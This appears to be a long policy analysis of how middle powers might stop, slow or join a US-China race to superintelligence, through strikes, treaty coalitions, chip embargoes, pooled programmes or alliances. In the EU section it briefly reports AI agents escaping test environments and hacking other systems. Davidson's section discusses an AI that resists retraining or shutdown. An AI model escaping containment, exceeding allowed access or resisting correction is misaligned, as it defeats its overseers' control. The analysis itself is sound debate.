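A leading AI programme would be even harder to stop than Iran's nuclear programme. A bombed reactor takes years to replace, but an AI developer can keep copies of a trained model in many places, and its researchers would still know their methods. Destroying a large share of the chips could cause a longer delay, since only a few factories can replace them, but the United States has far more data centres than Iran had enrichment plants.

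The balance of power would also be different. Israel and the United States attacked weaker states that had no nuclear weapons. A non-leading state that attacked an American frontier programme would be attacking a stronger, nuclear-armed state, and nothing in the nuclear record suggests that it would escape serious retaliation. The record is a closer parallel for a leading state that wanted to stop a middle power from catching up.

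### The data centres hit in the Iran war

States have already attacked data centres during a war. In March 2026 Amazon confirmed that drones had struck two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike nearby had damaged another in Bahrain. Local customers lost access to some cloud services. The United States and Israel were then attacking Iran, which was firing missiles and drones at targets across the Gulf.

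AI may have been part of Iran's reason for attacking the sites, but there is no good evidence that Iran was trying to slow American progress towards superintelligence. Iranian media suggested that the Bahrain site might support enemy military and intelligence work. American forces were using AI in the war, so Iran had an ordinary military interest in cloud computing. Hitting a famous American company was also a way to pressure Washington and its Gulf partners. The sites served customers in the region, and damaging them would have made little difference to frontier training in the United States.

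Mueller anticipated such attacks in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, noting that a war over something else, such as Taiwan, could lead either side to strike the other's AI industry for coercion or military advantage. A government already at war has much less to lose from such a strike, because its enemy is retaliating anyway. Theories that start with fear of superintelligence could therefore leave out the most likely cause of an attack on a frontier data centre.

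The Gulf strikes also show that a weaker state can damage an American company's computing power without attacking American territory. That lowers the risk of escalation for the attacker and moves some of the danger to the host country. The Emirates has sought large American data centres to gain a place in the AI economy, and the more important those sites become to a frontier programme, the more attractive they will be as targets for that programme's enemies.

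## Stopping superintelligence by treaty, sanctions and supply controls

A government that could not stop a rival's programme by force might still try to deprive the rival of chips, customers and trade, but it would probably fail if it acted alone. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that no middle power can reliably deter a superpower from racing, and that even a nuclear-armed one could make only a vague, all-or-nothing threat. Researchers at Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that work on the dangers of AI, have therefore designed a treaty that would let middle powers act together. Their plan, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, is the most detailed of its kind and could begin without American or Chinese consent.

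### How the coalition would work

Members would first accept limits on AI development at home and let others check their compliance. For these rules, the plan cites Articles IV to IX of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft would limit the computing power used in training, track chips and restrict dangerous research, potentially for decades. The United States and China are expected to lead that treaty, and the coalition plan is meant to bring them in if they refuse.

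Members would put pressure on outsiders in steps:

- As soon as the treaty took effect, they would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.
- As an outsider's research became more dangerous, they would tighten those controls, then move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
- In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

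The treaty would set red lines for AI research and attach a penalty to each. It aims mainly to prevent the automation of AI research, on the assumption that once a state had automated all the key steps, its lead could only grow. All members would impose each penalty simultaneously. Outsiders would know what to expect, and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition instead of punishing one country.

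One precedent for the plan is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans members from trading certain chemicals with non-members. The US Senate approved the convention in April 1997, days before it took effect, after American chemical companies lobbied for it partly to protect their exports. Trade restrictions can therefore influence even a superpower. But the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, whereas it is investing heavily in AI.

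The self-defence clause has a weaker legal basis. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the coalition would declare the most dangerous AI research an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. A treaty cannot take away the rights of states that never signed it, so the United States could treat any resulting attack as aggression. The clause would mainly stop members from condemning one another, and attacking a nuclear superpower would still be just as reckless.

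The hope is that the coalition would rarely need its harshest measures. As it grew, staying outside would become more damaging, and each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining first, leaving it to face the rest of the world alone.

### Who would have to sign

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, no member would have to impose penalties, so governments could show they were willing to act without provoking a superpower while they were still weak.

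The most obvious founders are rich democracies. Their shares, from International Monetary Fund estimates of GDP at market exchange rates and UN population figures for 2025, are roughly as follows:

| Member | GDP ($ trillion) | Share of world GDP | Population (million) | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 21.1 | 18.0% | 450 | 5.5% |
| Japan | 4.3 | 3.7% | 123 | 1.5% |
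| Britain | 4.0 | 3.4% | 69 | 0.8% |
| Canada | 2.3 | 1.9% | 41 | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 1.6% | 52 | 0.6% |
| Australia | 1.8 | 1.6% | 27 | 0.3% |
| Total | 35.4 | 30% | 762 | 9% |

The group easily meets the GDP threshold but has less than half the population it needs, a shortfall of about 880 million people. Adding India alone would close the gap, bringing the group to 27% of the world's population and 34% of its GDP. Without India, China or the United States, at least four more countries would have to join. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together would raise the group's share of the world's population to just over 21%.

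India would therefore have great bargaining power. In June 2026 Narendra Modi was asking for broader access to American models, not for limits on them. The EU is almost as hard to do without, since the other five countries have only 12% of world GDP. But EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 member governments, so Washington would need to win over only one to block them.

The thresholds also do not measure control of the chip supply, which an embargo on chips depends on. Taiwan would add less than 1% to either total, yet it makes nearly all the relevant chips. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it might not be able to sign.

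### What an embargo on chips could do

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, who co-wrote the plan, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that a ban is enforceable because so few companies can make advanced chips. But cutting off new chips would leave the old ones running. The world's computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. If America's is growing at the same rate and its supply of chips stopped completely, its capacity would be 55% of what it would otherwise have been after six months, and 30% after a year. American companies could still train models as large as today's and use them to look for better methods.

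The table gives rough estimates, based on how long chipmakers usually take to build factories and approve new materials.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | When chip supplies would suffer | Time to find a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, parts and repairs | Months for repairs, a year or more for new machines | Many years |
| Taiwan | Finished AI chips | Weeks | Several years |
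| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Weeks to months | One to three years |
| Japan | Photoresist and other materials | A few months, as stocks ran out | One to several years |

#### Dutch lithography

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines and produces about 70 a year. Most of the machines used to make AI chips and their memory are in Taiwan and South Korea, because Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. To hurt the United States by withholding machines, the Netherlands would also have to hurt Taiwan and South Korea, two of its most likely partners, unless those two stopped supplying American customers themselves.

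In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tests Dutch leverage by interviewing former American and Dutch officials. Between 2022 and 2024, the United States pressed the Dutch to stop selling China some of ASML's older machines, although China accounted for 70% of sales of that type in 2024. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 and imposed controls that June. The US government could have restricted the sales without Dutch agreement by using its foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. None of the former American officials gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting. They mostly wanted to protect the alliance, and several wished they had acted faster.

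ASML is vulnerable because it needs American technology itself. The light source for its EUV machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego, and it makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if it meets three conditions:

- the leading power cannot easily replace what it supplies
- losing the supply would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power
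- the middle power can survive retaliation for long enough, including retaliation in finance or defence.

The Netherlands clearly meets only the first. But a dispute over sales to China gave the Dutch no reason to risk destroying their most important technology company, so it is a poor test of what they would do if they feared for their sovereignty. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht calls such an embargo economically suicidal but thinks desperate countries might still impose one. The threat would therefore be most believable when a government thought it had little left to lose, which could be too late to stop the leader.

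The Dutch case also shows the danger of giving notice. ASML kept shipping machines to China under licence until January 2024, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. A coalition that published its penalties in advance would give American companies the same chance to stock up.

#### Taiwanese chips

Taiwan could do the most damage soonest to an American programme by embargoing chips, but it would also take the greatest risk. It relies on American weapons and possible American intervention to deter a Chinese invasion, and an embargo would remove one of Washington's strongest reasons to help. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, and the US government could order its factories there to keep supplying American customers. But those factories are much smaller than the company's Taiwanese operations, and much of the work of packaging chips with memory still takes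 place in Taiwan.

#### South Korean memory

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest. Washington could reserve Micron's output for its frontier programmes while Micron expanded, but much of Micron's production is in Japan and Taiwan, where a wider coalition might be able to stop it.

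South Korea would risk the protection of about 28,500 American troops. Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to bring new equipment into their large memory factories in China, so the US government could punish both companies without going through the South Korean government.

#### Japanese materials

Japanese companies dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which a lithography machine prints its pattern. The most advanced kinds spoil within months, which limits how much chipmakers can stockpile. Chipmakers have to test a replacement at length, because a small impurity can ruin a batch of chips.

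Japan's 2019 export restrictions on South Korea show how buyers can get around an embargo. Samsung reportedly obtained some photoresist from a Belgian plant partly owned by a Japanese company, and South Korean chip production continued. To prevent this, Japan would have to control its companies' foreign plants as well as its ports, while depending on the United States for its defence against China and North Korea.

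#### Who would gain from an embargo

All four embargoes would hurt the United States more than China, because China cannot buy EUV machines and gets few advanced chips from TSMC. Japan and the Netherlands could still damage Chinese production by withholding materials and refusing to repair older machines. But an embargo that treated both superpowers alike would narrow the American lead, giving Washington another reason to break the coalition.

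China could retaliate too. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that Chinese export controls have disrupted civilian and military supply chains and shown Beijing which foreign companies depend on its products. It warns that responding with similar controls could set off a cycle of restrictions that harms everyone.

Embargoes also encourage the target to make its own supplies. American controls made Chinese officials more determined to become self-sufficient, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that superpowers will need only "a handful of years" to build domestic supply chains. That looks optimistic for lithography, since ASML began investing in EUV in the 1990s and chipmakers did not use it for mass production until about 2019. The United States would have ASML's American subsidiaries to build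 on, and perhaps help from AI, but it would still need the mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes.

Meanwhile, Washington is organising many of the same suppliers for the opposite purpose. Its Pax Silica initiative aims to stop China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain, and Japan and South Korea signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The Atlantic Council notes that the EU has stayed out, but Sweden and Greece have joined. These governments can also use their position to bargain for access to American AI, as Forethought advises. Bargaining would be far less dangerous for them than an embargo.

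### Would the members stay?

Leicht thinks the coalition plan does not understate how much pressure a halt would require, but calls it "an outright impossible sell". Members would have no way to back down and would gain by defecting. The United States could offer individual members better access to AI, lower tariffs or stronger protection, starting with the one the others most needed.

Suppose ten members each lose 3 units from American pressure, and each adds two percentage points to the chance of preventing a disaster that would do 100 units of harm to every member. Together they raise that chance by 20 points, which is worth 20 units to each of them. But a member that leaves avoids the 3-unit loss and gives up only 2 units of expected benefit, so all ten have a reason to leave.

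One of the plan's authors has accepted in an online discussion that the first version does not deal with this problem, and has suggested heavy penalties for leaving. In the example, any penalty above 1 would be enough. A heavy penalty might also discourage governments from signing, especially those that expected a future election to change their policy.

The same author's other answer is that a government would be hard to bribe if it believed that even the best outcome of an American superintelligence would end its independence. In the example, a member that valued its loss from the disaster at more than 150 would stay even without a penalty. Allied leaders were far from this view in June 2026, when they responded to the American order by asking for the models back.

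Joint retaliation would work better against tariffs than against the loss of American protection. Other members could buy some of the goods that the United States refused, but they could not easily replace its troops and nuclear guarantee in South Korea or Japan. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, but neither has forces in Asia on that scale. A coalition led by countries that do not rely on the United States for defence would be less exposed, but it would control few of the chokepoints.

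Treaties and sanctions may also come too late. The paper acknowledges that once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, it may accept even complete economic isolation for a chance of total victory. The Chemical Weapons Convention took a decade to negotiate and more than four years after signature to enter into force. If AI companies' forecasts of three to five years are right, a treaty that moved at the same speed would arrive too late. The paper suggests that economic measures might still slow the superpowers enough for middle powers to organise a military deterrent, but that would bring back the risks of sabotage and war.

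### Checking for secret programmes

Like Barnett and Scher, Miotti thinks outsiders can monitor large data centres for now, but warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make this impossible within a few years. Miotti proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and lead a treaty to prevent it elsewhere. The article lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as responses to states outside the treaty, but not force.

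The coalition's treaty would be much harder to verify than an American-led one. Its inspectors could visit members' data centres but would have no right to enter American or Chinese ones. The coalition's red lines would depend on how far AI research had been automated, and it would have to judge that from outside for the countries that mattered most. A false alarm could lead dozens of countries to impose an embargo together, and they would find it harder than a single government to admit a mistake.

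Companies could also move forbidden work to countries outside the treaty. Even a few leading researchers might make a large difference to a programme there, since not many people can advance frontier AI.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept enough monitoring, and compare proposals for an international AI monopoly with the failed American plans of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. They suggest that steering AI development in safer directions may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. They also want to bring Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums, which would be useful with or without a ban but would not reveal a secret programme.

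### What members would give up

Until the superpowers joined, restrictions on foreign AI services would cut members off from many of the best models. Their hospitals and companies would have to use domestic systems or open-weight models they had already downloaded. A government would be imposing on itself the economic losses it feared from American restrictions.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares AI with the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricted to protect the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to restrict them, whereas Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion. Annual sales would be a fairer comparison, but the gap is still large. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter,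 an annual rate about 46 times the size of the chemical market. Ozone-friendly substitutes also let people keep their refrigerators, whereas a superintelligence would have no comparable substitute.

Those who proposed the coalition reply that extinction, permanent domination by one country and a major war would all be worse than giving up the benefits. According to the talk, a superpower also has a selfish reason to stop, because superintelligence could destroy the country that built it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a moratorium can serve a state's interests if the expected harm from losing control exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy. But states that do not expect superintelligence soon would see only the lost income.

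Political support for limiting superintelligence has grown, but few of the supporters run governments. Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have called for binding limits, possibly including a ban. Calling for limits is a much smaller step than a cabinet agreeing to impose sanctions on the United States.

### The EU's power over models

The EU already has a milder form of the coalition's trade restrictions. TNW reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments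 and hacked other systems.

These powers work best against products. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to assess and reduce the most serious risks of its models, and it will rarely train a separate model for one market. But a company could develop a superintelligence for its own use, or for the US government, without selling it in Europe. Some lawyers already argue that a research exemption prevents the EU from acting on the testing incidents.

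Leicht expects enforcement to weaken whenever it becomes a real burden, because American companies can ask Washington to threaten retaliation, and also argues that such rules work best when few politicians are paying attention, which is no longer true of AI. The planned investigations will be a good test of whether enforcement weakens. A request for documents would prove little, but an order to withdraw a leading American model would show that the Commission was willing to risk a trade dispute.

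Researchers have studied other middle powers less. Most research on them concerns what they should do about AI in general. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) instead compares the rules they have adopted for general-purpose models.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants the superpowers involved from the start, rather than forced to join later. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and its members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU.

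On November 29 the leaders of the AI Security Institute warned Burnham in a letter that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

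The United States and China should readily accept the principle, since Trump and Xi said much the same in Shenzhen. Independent checks will be harder to agree on because they would let foreigners see each country's most secret programmes. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs the support of both superpowers. Unlike the coalition, Britain proposes no penalty for refusing.

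The compact, as Burnham has described it, also would not limit how capable AI may become. A company could report its incidents, admit inspectors and keep people in charge while building a superintelligence. These measures would reduce the risk of an accident, but they would not reassure a government that feared American domination. A July 2026 proposal covered in Axios' *First look* (2026) comes closer to doing so by calling for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with development spread over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

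Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has also put the international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. This avoids a quarrel with American companies while Burnham seeks Washington's support, but Britain will be asking others to accept independent checks that its own law does not require.

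### The United Nations

Although the UN has the widest membership, it has the least power to stop a leading state, because the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto binding Security Council measures. The Council therefore could not impose sanctions on an American or Chinese programme.

The General Assembly has concentrated on information and discussion. In August 2025 it created a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI. Neither covers military AI, and the panel may not prescribe policy to governments in its reports. The panel could still help countries such as Vietnam and Brazil, which have few specialists of their own, to judge how fast AI is advancing. The United States, which had earlier rejected any central control of AI by international bodies, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

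A separate campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments during the General Assembly's meeting in September 2025 for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. Its examples of red lines did not include superintelligence, although one organiser said that a limit on self-improving AI was meant to cover systems that might lead to it. Supporters hope that governments will turn to such limits after a serious accident. Leicht objects that many powerful decision-makers have never heard of the campaign, and that Washington would not let other countries dictate its AI policy. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement.

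## Joining the race by building a programme or siding with a leader

A government that cannot stop the race may try to share its rewards. It can build a frontier programme, almost certainly with other countries, or side with the United States or China in return for access to what they build. Many governments also want a weaker model of their own in reserve, in case a foreign supplier cuts them off.

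### What a frontier programme would need

Cost estimates differ about a hundredfold, mainly because they count different things. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a proposal on the OECD's AI policy website, estimates that training one of today's leading models costs hundreds of millions of dollars and will cost several billion within a few years. It compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training, then each run the finished model on their own machines. If ten of them split a $5 billion training run, each would pay $500 million.

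Anton Leicht estimates in *The Moonshot* (2026) that building a programme would cost $500 billion over four years. Leicht assumes that it would need roughly as much computing power as one major American developer has already scheduled. A developer spends only a small part of its money on the final training run. It also needs chips for experiments, for further training after the main run, and for the coding agents that speed up its own research. Leicht warns that the figures could be well off but should be the right order of magnitude.

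| Input | Leicht's estimate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $500 billion over four years | Five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 |
| Chips | At least 3 million from Nvidia's Blackwell generation | Japan's Noetra project plans to use about 27,500 newer ones |
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion of the total | The EU and its members offer up to €10 billion for AI "gigafactories" |
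| Power | 5–6 gigawatts | The planned US–UAE campus in Abu Dhabi would use 5 |
| Existing companies | $25 billion to buy about half the sector | None of them has come close to the frontier |

Governments could fund a joint programme at $125 billion a year if they cared enough. Leicht thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia, and the programme would cost them about 0.5% of their combined GDP. For South Korea alone, it would cost 6.6% of GDP, more than twice what the country spends on defence.

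Keeping up would be harder than catching up once. If a Blackwell-class chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, three million of them would equal 7.5 million H100s, or more than two-fifths of the world total that Stanford HAI reported in 2026. But if world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the same chips would make up 4% of the total two years later.

The chips also make the programme politically vulnerable, because Nvidia is an American company and the US government could refuse export licences for a project it disliked. Brookings expects that any independent effort might face conditions on chip exports, tighter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through security relationships. The programme would therefore need American consent until all its chips had arrived, even though it is meant to end dependence on the United States.

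Electricity is less of an obstacle than it seems. The Carnegie Endowment modelled the finances of an American data centre and found that a one-year delay would cost more than a doubling of electricity prices. Computing equipment accounts for most of the investment and costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference. A coalition should therefore start wherever it can get permits and grid connections fastest. Leicht suggests nuclear power in France and Finland, renewables in Australia, Scandinavia and Iberia, and former industrial sites in Germany, which built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

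Talent is harder to assess. According to the proposal on the OECD site, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count would include a French researcher working in California, whom a new programme would have to persuade to leave. Leicht doubts that such researchers would join a project built around Mistral in France or Cohere in Canada, and favours putting those companies' staff under new leaders.

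### What countries are building now

| Country | Main effort | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Public support for competing teams of companies | Models close behind the leaders |
| France | Mistral, and data centres financed largely by private investors | A European supplier of models and computing power |
| Japan | Noetra, backed by 44 companies and organisations | AI for robots and factories |
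| India | Subsidised computing power and models for Indian languages | Wide use at home and a domestic fallback |
| United Arab Emirates | A large campus for American companies, and some open-weight models | Privileged access to the American frontier |

South Korea comes closest to chasing the frontier. In 2025 its government set a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes a 100-trillion-won growth fund (about $70 billion) as part of the effort. Brookings reports that Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025 includes eight from South Korea, 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Four more Korean models from the first half of 2026 have joined the list, but they are still not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips,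 but that is less than a tenth of Leicht's figure, and the chips are for many companies as well as the government.

Mistral still develops models but has expanded into hosting other companies' models and selling computing power. Brookings notes Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. These changes could make Mistral a sounder business without bringing France closer to superintelligence.

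Noetra wants to use data from Japanese factories and machines, which American developers cannot easily get, rather than compete with the leading chatbots. It plans a multimodal model around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robots around 2030. If AI company leaders are right that superintelligence is three to five years away, it would arrive at about the same time as these models and could make them obsolete.

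India's national AI mission had made about 38,000 chips available to researchers and companies by late 2025. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) groups India with Brazil, Mexico and South Africa as countries whose AI strategies do not aim to win on model capabilities. Tran considers India a leader in software services and engineering talent, but not in frontier models or advanced hardware.

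For most of these countries, a domestic model is a backup that could keep a tax office or hospital running if an American supplier withdrew. It would be much less useful against an enemy with a better model. Leicht argues in *import imperatives* that having weaker AI than its adversaries leaves a country with an unacceptable security deficit.

A foreign open-weight model can provide much of the same insurance for almost nothing. Brookings therefore sees little commercial sense in spending heavily on another general-purpose model. A domestic effort needs other justifications, such as better support for local languages or a trained workforce that could continue the work if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models.

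### Pooling the effort

In Leicht's plan, the coalition would set up a new company run much like an American AI developer. Member governments would carry most of the risk and in return would own the company, as European governments once owned much of Airbus. They could later sell some of their shares. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company, so that officials did not interfere in its research.

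As with the treaty coalition, the United States could try to buy off members one at a time. Leicht gives the example of offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht also doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend heavily on American protection. To discourage members from leaving, the plan would have them commit most of their money and staff at the start and give up their stake if they left.

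That should work while the project is going well. A member that had invested $30 billion would reject an American offer worth $10 billion as long as it expected its stake to keep at least a third of its value. But if the project fell behind, the stake would lose value just as access to American models became more attractive. A second-best project may not be profitable, either. Leicht notes that xAI, an American company near the frontier, has been renting computing power to its competitor Anthropic.

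European governments have both succeeded and failed at this kind of cooperation. Brookings attributes the success of Airbus partly to binding orders from customers and a single company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, a European attempt to create a shared cloud, had a standards association but little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. The physics laboratory CERN is another common precedent, but it did not have to beat a well-funded rival to market.

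The EU's gigafactories are the largest shared effort so far. On July 30, 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven, and it hopes that up to €10 billion in public funding will attract at least €20 billion in private investment. If each had 100,000 chips, the seven together would have less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks one frontier programme needs, and many different users would share them. The first should open around mid-2028.

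Brookings proposes a coalition with a more modest aim. Members would share large training runs, computing power and testing, but each would decide how to use the results. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers care who controls the system as well as what it costs. Competing on price would be a mistake, since China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Even this plan would need several hundred billion dollars, but governments could provide some of it through purchases they already make. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so 1% of their spending would be twice the public money offered for the gigafactories.

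In an interview published by 80,000 Hours in July 2026, Leicht favours an alliance-wide supply chain in which the United States and the middle powers each do what they are good at. Reed's summary of the interview appears to misread Leicht as wanting middle powers to build frontier models together. *The Moonshot* invites readers to treat that plan either as a serious proposal or as proof that it could never work, and calls bargaining with the United States the best chance of a good outcome.

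The blogger guywj, replying to *The Moonshot* in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests a cheaper way to find out whether the coalition would hold. The same countries would first pool the chokepoints and other assets they already have and bargain for access together. If that failed because members broke ranks, they would have learned this before spending $500 billion. But a coalition that spent two years bargaining would start building even further behind.

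### The Vassal's Wager

Siding with a leader costs much less. The researchers who designed the coalition treaty call this the Vassal's Wager, because a state that makes it would have no recourse if its patron later turned on it. For the wager to pay off, the patron must:

- reach superintelligence before its rival, without a devastating war on the way
- keep control of its AI
- respect its ally's sovereignty afterwards, although nobody could make it do so.

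A rough calculation shows why the choice of patron is not obviously better than neutrality. Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of winning and China 30%, and either has an 80% chance of keeping control. An American ally thinks a victorious United States would respect its sovereignty with probability 0.7 and a victorious China with probability 0.3. Its chance of a good outcome is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.46.

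If the same country stayed neutral, it might put those two probabilities at 0.6 and 0.5. Its chance would again be about 46%, because the better treatment it could expect from the United States by taking its side is almost cancelled out by worse treatment from China. If the United States had a 90% chance of winning, siding with it would give the country a 53% chance, compared with 47% if it stayed neutral. Siding with a patron therefore helps most when the patron is the clear favourite, but such a patron has less need of allies and can offer them worse terms.

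Beyond testing some of the patron's models, an ally can do little to improve the patron's chance of keeping control of its AI systems. Helping the patron race faster could leave it less time to make those systems safe.

Whether the patron would respect its ally is the hardest part to judge. States normally live in what political scientists call anarchy, with no authority above them, and a badly treated ally can look for help elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues warn that a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy. The patron would then have no rival for the ally to turn to.

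In *a roadmap for ai middle powers*, Leicht warns that a state-run American project might not share its results even with close allies, and cites the history of nuclear weapons. Britain contributed scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear sharing. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and the United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. Britain regained that cooperation partly by showing that it could build the weapons without American help, and few American allies could do the same in AI.

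### What the UAE gave and what it got

The United Arab Emirates is one of the clearest examples of a state trading capital and energy for access to AI. In May 2025, it and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The first large project there is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. A photograph in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) shows conference visitors inspecting a model of the site in November 2025, when it was under construction.

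The Emirates provides the land, electricity and much of the money. It also agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those at home, and to tighten its rules so that American technology would not reach China. In return it expected a large supply of chips. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would allow imports of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies the rest.

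The licences came more slowly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, about a third of the company's reported share for one year. The Emirates needs further licences as it expands, so the United States can ask for something else in return for each one.

Chatham House regards the Emirates as a valued partner rather than a vassal, because the country bargained from strength. That is a fair description of the deal, which brings the Emirates investment and computing power even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. But hosting American data centres exposed the country to Iranian drone strikes in March 2026, and the deal did not exempt it from the American order that June.

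Few other states could copy the Emirates' agreement with the United States. Norway and Saudi Arabia have both energy and capital, but Vietnam has little capital to spare, and most European countries would struggle to offer as much power as quickly. The agreement also would not restrain the United States if it gained a decisive advantage. American companies would operate most of the chips in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates could seize the buildings but could not train or maintain the best models.

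### Davidson's two-stage plan

Tom Davidson of Forethought has tried to design terms of support that would still hold after the leading state wins the race. He advises middle powers against building their own frontier models, because they would struggle to catch up with the United States. He argues that they should instead help the United States beat China, and insist on a reward while it still needs them.

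In the first stage, states without frontier AI would keep as much economic and military leverage as possible. They would host secure data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier AI, buy large stakes in AI companies, and use American models so widely that cutting off their access would be expensive. They would also build factories, robots and power supplies, which become more valuable as AI improves. Nuclear states would keep their ability to retaliate after an attack.

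The plan depends on middle powers being willing to send their chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refused to share its AI. Davidson admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider. The threat would be particularly hard for Japan to make, because Japan would be strengthening the country it most fears. The threat would also work only if China offered better access, and Chinese promises would be no easier to enforce than American ones.

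Davidson also suggests giving allies "kill switches" on American data centres, so that allies could destroy the centres if the United States broke its word. This would deter a betrayal only if an ally was willing to use the switch against a much stronger country. The United States would have a strong incentive to disable the switches as soon as it could, and hackers might get control of them first.

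The second stage applies if the United States is heading for total dominance anyway. Middle powers should first demand a slowdown, and also demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else. In the optimistic version, it would give up an option it did not much want, and in return other countries would cooperate and not attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

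Davidson also sets out the main objection. To be binding, the refusal would have to survive everything the United States might try, including retraining the system, switching it off or building a stronger one. The American government would have to hand over military and political power to an AI permanently, which voters might reasonably consider insane. Other countries would also find it very hard to verify that the refusal was binding. They could not rely on inspecting how developers trained the system, because they would need to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

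This conflicts with the fear of losing control. A superintelligence that its owner could not correct would protect Canada or France only if its developers had trained it perfectly, and any mistake would be permanent. Davidson expects a more realistic version to transfer control gradually, with no clear point after which people could not take it back. While people could still take control back, the promise would depend on whether the government that made it could be trusted.

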